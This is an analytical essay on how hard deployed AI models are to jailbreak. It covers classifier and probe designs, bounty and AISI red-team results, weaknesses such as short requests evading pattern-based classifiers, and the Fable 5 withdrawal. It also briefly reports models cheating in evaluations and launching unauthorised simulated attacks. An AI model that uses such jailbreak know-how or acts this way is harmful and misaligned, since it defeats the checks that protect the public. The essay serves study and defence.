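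A harmful answer usually has a harmless opening, so labelling every token in it as harmful would train the probe to flag harmless introductions. The researchers instead averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position in the text in proportion to exp(*z*/*τ*), where *z* is the averaged score and *τ* is a constant they set to 1. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 20 times as much as one with a score of 0. Training therefore penalises the probe heavily for a confident false alarm, but hardly at all for treating the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless. The averaging keeps a single odd word from stopping an answer.

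In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination caught more jailbreaks than a pair of ordinary classifiers because the probe and the classifier made fewer of the same mistakes.

Testers attacked each version under a similar bounty, with eight questions and a top prize that rose from $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last attack column shows the number of attacks that got answers to all eight at that level.

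| System | Running cost (old design = 100) | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The clearest achievement is the reduction in compute. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% in compute when it guards Claude Opus 4, which is low enough to run it on every conversation.

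The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's summary suggests. The company's 87% drop compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 points from the first paper. The drop is about a third when measured against the old design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which the system ran in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

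The first row of the table is the most relevant to how much effort a universal jailbreak takes. Nobody found one in the 2025 prototype, which refused 44% of traffic. When the researchers rebuilt the same design to refuse less than 0.1%, testers found four, reporting an average of 27 hours each. The questions, the prizes and the model behind the classifiers had also changed, among other things, but much of the prototype's strength probably came from refusing so much traffic.

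The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, at one in 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate, testers would have expected to find between three and four. Even if nothing had improved, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The result is encouraging, but a second discovery would have doubled the rate.

### False positives return with a stronger model

The low refusal rate on Sonnet 4.5 didn't carry over to Fable 5, because Anthropic gave the newer model a very wide safety margin in biology. It had found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could significantly help somebody develop a biological weapon. The company decided that missing a harmful request would now do more damage, so it accepted many more false positives, even though the classifiers had not become worse.

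The August 2026 update, which removed most of these blocks, relied on a constitution, as the 2025 system did. Researchers expanded its descriptions of harmless uses in much more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. Students, doctors and patients asking about a blood test gained most. This fits the earlier finding that a good list of allowed subjects helps a classifier tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

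Better rules helped professional biologists much less. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker may send the same request. Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and the company plans to serve these users by checking who they are.

### How much a failed attack proves

The final system survived an estimated 1,736 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a steady rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. With 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out only rates above about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, for testers of the same kind working under the same rules.

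Finding no universal jailbreak in the later 1,736-hour test is far from proof that nobody can break the system. The public challenge of 2025 produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If a system were equally easy to break, a 1,736-hour test would find no universal jailbreak about 63% of the time. The later result is therefore poor evidence that the system had become harder to break, and the number of lesser vulnerabilities is more informative.

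Total hours can also mislead. The 4,720 hours in the first bounty come to about 26 per active tester, and the 3,700 hours in the public challenge to about 11 per participant. Many of those people presumably failed with the same well-known techniques. The one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours, by the finder's account. If participants give up after a day or two, a contest could miss an attack that takes one person three weeks.

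Pay affects how long testers persist. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first bounty, or about $20 per estimated hour, and the prizes in the public challenge came to about $15 per hour. Most participants won nothing. These are low wages for experienced security testers, who may have had better uses for their time. The first bounty also paid for half-detailed answers, so testers had little reason to improve a technique that already qualified. Cunningham and colleagues later added a bonus for more detailed answers and shifted the rewards towards techniques that worked on more questions.

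Some of the rules made the contests easier than a real attack. In the public challenge, an automatic grader told participants almost immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants had a fixed target. In normal use, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and closed the gaps they found. A universal jailbreak may therefore take an amateur more effort than the contest figures suggest.

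An expert may need much less effort. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The table above shows none for that version after 569,000 attempts. According to *Claude 4 You*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, FAR.AI found a simple universal jailbreak of Claude 4's safeguards in a six-hour test. Six hours and several thousand hours can both be accurate, because different people did the testing. A government assessing the threat from a hostile state should give more weight to the six-hour figure.

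Anthropic wrote on June 30, 2026 that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The value of that statement depends on who had been looking and for how long.

All these figures also depend on people doing the searching. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's classifier for GPT-5. The attack took months to develop, and both companies have since added countermeasures. Few attackers could do that work today. But a team that builds such a tool does most of the work once, and each further jailbreak may then need little skilled labour. The hours that human testers spent without success would then be a poor guide to the effort needed for a second jailbreak.

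## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of deployed models

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in 2023 to test advanced AI systems. Its staff have attacked the safeguards of successive generations of models, so their results show how the difficulty of jailbreaking has changed. In AISI's first technical findings, published in May 2024, basic attacks got harmful answers to nearly every request.

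In December 2025, the testers were still breaking every system they tried, but some took much longer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, presented the same comparison that month in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). He called the change real progress, but thought defenders were still "a long way from cracking it" given that dedicated adversaries keep improving too.

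### How a test works

The testers, usually working with the developer, pose as attackers. They take requests that the developer's policy forbids and look for a technique that gets the model to answer across the whole range. A publicly known attack may be enough, as it was for the older model in the comparison. Otherwise they develop a new one, sometimes using software. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session in which a custom algorithm sent a model thousands of prompts until the model gave instructions for making a lethal mixture.

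The testers then tell the developer what they found and help fix it. Beaumont (2025) reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that this work with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. AISI's claim to have broken every system therefore applies to each system as it was when tested, and the developer may have fixed that vulnerability since.

AISI calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to a given model and produces answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The accuracy requirement matters because some jailbreaks make a model perform worse, as Anthropic's testers found with Claude Opus 4. Davies adds that the technique should help a user complete a harmful process that takes many exchanges, so eliciting a single offensive remark does not qualify. AISI does not specify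 what percentage of requests must succeed, so its results are not strictly comparable with those of FAR.AI and Anthropic, which set numerical cutoffs.

### Expert hours as a measure

If every system fails, the time an expert needs to break each one can still distinguish a strong safeguard from a weak one, which a count of failures can't do. It also gives a rough idea of what an attack would cost. Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

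Each published time seems to come from a single search, and luck strongly affects how long a search takes. If jailbreaks turn up at random at a steady rate and two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that either search takes at least *k* times as long as the other is 2/(*k* + 1). For *k* = 40, that is about 5%. AISI also chose this pair to illustrate progress, which makes luck a somewhat more plausible explanation. The testers' methods are better evidence of progress than the ratio. They broke the older model with a known attack but had to invent a universal jailbreak for the newer one.

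The testers also had more experience and better tools by the time they attacked the newer model, so the 40-fold increase may understate how much the safeguards improved. But expert hours don't measure the computing that an automated attack uses, and nobody can convert them into the hours an ordinary criminal would need. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

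### Where safeguards are strong

The government wrote of "huge strides" in its announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but these were mostly in biology and only at some companies.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
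| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Safeguards within a single model vary in strength because the company focused mostly on biological weapons. AISI adds that a category with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because blocking it inconveniences fewer people. Some forbidden requests worked without a jailbreak, even in a category the developer had tried to protect. A company can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards while users post embarrassing answers on social media.

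The tenfold gap between developers would be weak evidence alone, because by the formula above, two equally strong systems would produce a gap that large about 18% of the time. But AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and FAR.AI's later tests found an even wider gap between companies.

Open-weight models are the easiest to break, 15 times easier than closed ones according to the summary of Davies's talk. Anyone can run a copy without the outer safeguards and cheaply remove its refusal training. AISI observed in 2026 that developers can't undo such a release, which matters in deciding whether to publish weights. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found the safety measures of the open models it tested largely ineffective.

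A developer could instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models and left their other abilities largely intact, though further training could sometimes restore what the filtering had removed.

### Cleverer models are not much harder to break

AISI found that more capable models tended to be only slightly harder to jailbreak, although some researchers had hoped that more intelligent models would recognise the attempts. It used data from a public contest, run with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents, and compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The R² was 0.097, so a linear relationship with the science score accounts for less than 10% of the variation in resistance.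 Davies acknowledges the slight tendency, but it was tiny compared with the 40-fold change that came from targeted investment.

A science exam is a crude measure of whether a model can recognise manipulation, and Davies calls it flawed. Greater ability can also help the attacker, because a capable model may understand a disguised request that a weaker classifier can't. Ball and colleagues exploited this weakness in their proof.

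OpenAI's results fit the same explanation. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 as a meaningful step up in cybersecurity ability. Yet when testers attacked the flagship version, Sol, without the surrounding safeguards, it resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI had added classifiers that read the model's activations and systems that look for patterns across conversations, and the complete system blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before.

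The next model improved at the inner layer too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques. At these rates, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would get at least one answer from Sol 99.5% of the time and from Astra 59% of the time. Astra's refusal rate is an obstacle for someone who needs many answers in a row, but not for someone who needs only one. The test also uses attacks that OpenAI already had, and Nasr and colleagues showed that results on known attacks can be a poor predictor of results on new ones.

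### The record in 2026

In February, AISI published the automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. From then until late November, it announced no jailbreak test of a named model on its red-team page. Several posts from that period concern what models do without being asked, such as cheating in evaluations. AISI's published results on particular models are mostly about their capabilities, and some of the safeguard results appeared elsewhere.

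| Time in 2026 | Model | What AISI examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | Completed 73% of expert-level tasks |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Hacking ability | Second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks |
| By May | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model | Safeguards against hacking | Broken in about six hours |
| Before the June launch | Claude Fable 5 | Safeguards against hacking | Partial jailbreak |
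| July | Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot | Hacking ability | Behind the leading closed US models |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Behaviour in simulations | More unauthorised attacks on software suppliers than earlier OpenAI models |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Hacking ability, safeguards off | Completed AISI's hardest simulated attack |

The six-hour result, which The Star reported, probably concerns GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published a month earlier, describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date. Lasting six hours on hacking may have been an improvement over the best-defended model of 2025, which lasted seven hours on biology, because Davies had found models much easier to jailbreak on other subjects.

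OpenAI responded partly by automating the search for universal jailbreaks. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, it used more than 700,000 hours of computing on this search, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. FAR.AI's outside test broke neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the test found no universal jailbreak for either model that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000, and that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among the four models tested.

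### One technique on 23 models

In 2026, an independent researcher tested the same jailbreak technique on 23 models from seven providers, using 179 forbidden requests about weapons and hacking. An answer counted as a success only if an automated grader gave it full marks for being specific and helpful. On the nine most vulnerable models, the technique succeeded on 84% to 100% of requests.

Three recent Anthropic models gave no fully harmful answer under the attack, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered every request. Among Meta's models, the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick answered nearly every request, but the newer Muse Spark 1.1, which has safeguards around the model, gave no full answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 hacking requests when it ran without extended reasoning.

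Letting a model reason for longer before answering had mixed effects. Success against Kimi K2.5 fell from 99% to 24%, but success against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 92% to 99%. A biologist who reviewed some of the Gemini and Grok answers judged them extensive and actionable in detail. The biologist also judged that the instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically flawed, so a full score from the grader didn't always mean the answer was usable.

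The technique had taken only two or three hours to get working on a single model in September 2025. The researcher began warning developers that month, and some fixed the weakness while others kept releasing vulnerable models. A score of zero may therefore reflect a fix aimed at this technique. The high scores are more informative because they show that several companies were selling or giving away models that a known attack still broke.

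### Does every model break?

Skilled people can get some forbidden answers out of almost any deployed model, but it is less certain that they can find a universal jailbreak for every model. AISI had found one for every system it tested up to December 2025, but it had only partly succeeded against Fable 5 by the time that model launched, and FAR.AI had failed to find one for either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. As with Anthropic's bounties, these failures don't show that either model is secure.

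AISI concentrated on the most capable models and those most likely to be used where mistakes have serious consequences, and added some open-weight ones, so its sample was not random. Its total of more than 30 systems covers all its research, and it doesn't say how many of those systems' safeguards it attacked. Even if the testers had broken all of 30 randomly chosen systems, the result would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with nearly one in ten similar systems resisting them.

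The sample is probably biased toward better-protected models, because companies that invite a government red team to attack their models are likely to take safeguards more seriously than those that don't. If AISI's experts can break the tested models' safeguards, an untested model from a less careful company is probably weaker. This inference doesn't extend to future models with better safeguards, and there is some reason to expect such models, since Davies attributes the progress so far to investment.

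The testers also differ from most attackers. They do this work full time, can build on two years of earlier attacks, and have little reason to fear having their accounts closed when they work with the developer. Their success is therefore a better guide to what a hostile state could do than to what a lone amateur could.

### What the safeguards now hold back

The consequences of a successful jailbreak have grown much faster than the time needed to find one. At the end of 2025, the models AISI tested rarely got past the opening stages of a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into. A year later, AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a range that took five months to design and build. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with no planted way in. Security specialists had reviewed its design. The testers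 switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure their ability.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which agrees with OpenAI's statement in July that the model could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

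The range was easier than a real target in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real defender might notice an intruder who spent 15 hours exploring the network. Still, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design, took the result seriously and warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of such models changes the risks for all organisations.

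At these prices, the safeguards may account for much of an attacker's cost. Suppose a criminal paid $14,000 for a universal jailbreak of a model this capable and used it against 100 networks. The jailbreak would add $140 per network, slightly less than the median cost of running GPT-6.2 Astra. If the developer closed the account after the first network, the jailbreak would cost more than 80 times as much as running the model. So how quickly a developer notices misuse can matter more than whether finding the jailbreak initially takes seven hours or seventy.

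The biological risk is similar, though the user still has to do laboratory work. AISI found that non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) examined whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone evade the screening meant to keep dangerous biological material from the wrong people. An early version of the model rarely refused when the outer classifiers were disabled. Every version with full safeguards refused, so a user of the finished product would have seen no problem. But refusals on this task depended almost entirely on the classifiers, so one jailbreak that got past them would have been enough to get the model's help. SecureBio reported the weakness before launch, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused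 every request even without the classifiers.

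## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, so its classifiers were the main barrier between the public and that model's hacking ability. Three days later, after Amazon warned that its researchers had bypassed the classifiers, the US government imposed export controls that took Fable 5 offline until July 1. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

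### What the classifiers held back

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, less than three months before the launch Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release a model of this class to the public. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on the problem in the final month by moving staff from other teams.

Anthropic tested whether models could turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control of the software. It reported that Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of 250 trials, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Opus 4.8 handles most of the requests that the classifiers block, so the tenfold gap is a rough measure of what an attacker would gain by getting past the classifiers. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so neither model would do as well against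 the real browser.

Several teams attacked the safeguards before launch.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
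| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two attacks, about five days on each | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers | About 20 hours on ransomware | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Partial jailbreak |

Anthropic said at launch that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* repeated the claim. But most of those hours seem to have gone into the public bounty, where people attacked Opus 4.8. That model had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe, because a probe has to be trained on the model it monitors. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after a block, and a real attacker might do both.

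The UK institute's result was the most worrying. Its testers told Anthropic that they were still modifying their attack and that it might eventually work for complete tasks. They also warned against using the times they reported to compare Fable 5 with other models, because their testing period was short and they had to adapt their methods to long tasks. Anthropic published all this in the technical report on launch day, so the government team's partial success was public from the start.

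The classifiers were better suited to long attacks than short ones. In another exploit-writing test, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. 10a Labs noticed that the classifiers responded to the pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces had appeared together. A short request that resembles routine maintenance contains much less of that pattern for them to detect.

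### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had jailbroken Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* says at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

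Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and offered no details of the threat.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it barred all foreign nationals from using either model, whether in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order was an export control, a rule about which foreigners may receive sensitive goods or technology, so Americans were still free to use the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. the company had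 cut off everyone.

The administration had few other tools. President Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release ten days earlier, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the order was voluntary and deliberately avoided a licensing system. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the launch date several times and heard no objection. Other sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear the launch would be the order's first test case (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both accounts could be true, since officials who raised no objection beforehand might still have expected quick cooperation if something went wrong.

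### What Amazon's researchers found

Most of what is public about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic, experts who read the report, and unnamed officials. Anthropic says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its first statement, on June 12, the company mentioned only a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known and left out the demonstration code, which is the part most likely to worry a security official.

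Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

The comparison is good evidence that these answers gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique. Success at a task that even a small model can do doesn't show how much of the stronger model's ability the technique would unlock. Testing that would require trying the technique on a flaw that Mythos 5 can exploit and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic describes no such trial in its announcement, though its staff or the government's may have run one.

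Officials gave a far more alarming account, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, disagreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but unlike the officials, she gave her opinion under her own name.

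Anthropic's later policy fits her reading. In September it released a successor, Fable 5.1, and it lets every user of that model look for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block searches in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to be working without the source. So within three months, the company had decided that the main thing Amazon's researchers obtained was safe enough to offer to everyone, though it still blocked the general public from using the model to write exploits.

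### The case for the order

A jailbreak of Fable 5 could have done more damage than a jailbreak of any other public model. Someone who got past its classifiers would have had access to a model that wrote Firefox exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8. An administration official told Axios that other models did not worry the government in the same way because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

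Officials also had to act before they knew how far Amazon's technique could be extended. The UK testers had considerably extended their own jailbreak in about two days. If Amazon's technique could be extended similarly, waiting for a full analysis would have given attackers time to develop it. Fable 5 was already available to the public, and nobody could be sure who else had found the weakness.

Amazon was a credible source for the warning because it stood to lose money if Anthropic's best product went offline, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. The National Security Agency reportedly confirmed a bypass, which would mean the finding didn't rest on Amazon's word alone, and Anthropic later called the technique a bypass too. But confirming that a bypass exists doesn't establish how much it unlocks.

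David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said in a public post reported by Tom's Hardware that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei declined, and the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

The two accounts are closer than they appear. Nobody disputes that Fable 5 was still online when the order arrived, almost three hours after the reported 90-minute deadline. According to Nolan's summary of Politico's reporting, Amodei spent his calls with officials arguing that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in an afternoon, so it had to choose that day whether to take the model down while it worked on one, and it chose to leave the model up.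 Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the episode.

### The case against it

Anthropic's main objection was that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would set a standard that essentially stopped all new releases by the leading developers. By the end of 2025, the UK institute had broken every system it had examined, which supports the premise that all safeguards are vulnerable. It is a separate question whether a known bypass should count for more when the model is unusually dangerous.

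Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter against the order, Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS. The signatories wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. They also disputed that Fable 5 gave attackers a unique advantage, saying AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). This is a good answer to the worry about what Amazon's researchers actually obtained, but a poor one to the worry about what a broader jailbreak would release, because Mythos 5 was far better at writing exploits than the models already on sale.

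The order was also poorly suited to the threat. As written, it restricted only foreigners, though an American criminal could have used the bypass just as easily. It also covered Mythos 5, but Anthropic had already lifted the relevant safeguards from that version, so a flaw in Fable 5's classifiers did not make Mythos 5 more dangerous. Its users, vetted organisations that defend critical software, lost access for at least two weeks.

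The withdrawal also caused problems outside the United States. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it was withdrawn. French politicians, among them the former prime minister Édouard Philippe, concluded that a country relying on American models could lose access to them at any time. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. A company that expects a shutdown has a reason to leave partial jailbreaks out of its technical reports.

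Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and the administration had designated the company a "supply chain risk". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about whether the decision rested on objective security concerns. Sacks denied any connection. The quarrel may have made both sides trust each other less on the Friday of the calls, but a warning from one of Anthropic's own investors would have needed attention anyway.

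Much of the dispute rests on one side's word.

| Claim | Who makes it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic declined to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Sacks and unnamed officials | A source close to Anthropic denies refusing a fix |
| Anthropic had 90 minutes and no details | Sources close to Anthropic | Officials describe hours of talks |
| The technique opened Mythos's full hacking ability | Unnamed officials, to Fox Business | Anthropic and Moussouris disagree |
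| A Chinese-linked group had already used the technique | Unnamed sources, to Semafor | Anthropic says the White House never raised it |
| Weaker models could match everything in Amazon's report | Anthropic, from its own tests | Several outside experts who read the report said other models had similar abilities |

If true, the Chinese claim would have been the strongest reason for acting so fast, because a hostile group would already have been exploiting the weakness. But it is also the least supported claim, and Semafor, whose story Nolan relays, said it was unclear what evidence the government had.

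### The terms of the return

Sacks said publicly that the government wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak at issue. Officials also reportedly demanded that the company block jailbreaks before releasing Fable 5 again. No developer could have met that demand if it covered every jailbreak, but if it covered only the technique in Amazon's report, it was an ordinary request for a security fix.

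The outcome fits the second reading. On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after a review. That same day, Anthropic said publicly that it still expected people to find more jailbreaks, including some harmful ones.

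Anthropic's fix was a new classifier, which it says it trained in close cooperation with the government. The classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. If the failure rate were as high as 1% and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that do get through lack the detail an attacker would need, and 99 blocked requests would be easy to notice. A bigger uncertainty is how well the classifier handles variations, because the 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported. Nasr and colleagues found that defences which stop a fixed attack often fail when the attacker adapts.

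The fix, a new classifier, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which many customers had bought the model to do. Anthropic said it would refine the classifier, and Fable 5.1 later blocked defensive coding work much less often than Fable 5 had.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the department thought highly of the safeguards on a product that another part had restricted as unsafe. The two positions are compatible, because strong safeguards can still have a gap. But Anthropic has an interest in presenting CAISI's view as favourable.

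Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them.
- It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for the government's own tests.
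- It would work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Some of this work extended what the company had been doing for nearly two years. The company also opened a channel for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

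None of the four commitments gives the government a veto over a release, but officials may have gained something close to one in practice. An administration official told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first, and another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic and Warner both wanted Congress to replace this arrangement with a process set out in law. Even on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process was transparent and based on technical facts.

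### Claims of a universal jailbreak

Pliny the Liberator, a hacker well known for jailbreaking AI models, claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its launch. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny published screenshots as evidence and said that a method using several AI agents had produced useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It added that Pliny had got the model to stop refusing, which is possible with nearly any language model, but had not got past the separate classifiers. Outsiders can't easily check which model wrote an answer in a screenshot, so the claim that Fable 5 didn't write some of them rests on Anthropic's word.

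In July, after the model's return, Pliny claimed a universal jailbreak. A few striking answers would not establish one. By early December 2026, no developer or testing organisation appears to have publicly confirmed a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or its successors.

Independent tests support this, with some qualifications. FAR.AI's tests found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) instead measured how often automated attacks get an answer to a single harmful request. Franco used another language model to write and revise attacks for 7,826 requests, ranging from hate speech to malware. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies rated the answer harmful.

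| Model | Repeated search for a working prompt | One persuasive rewording | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
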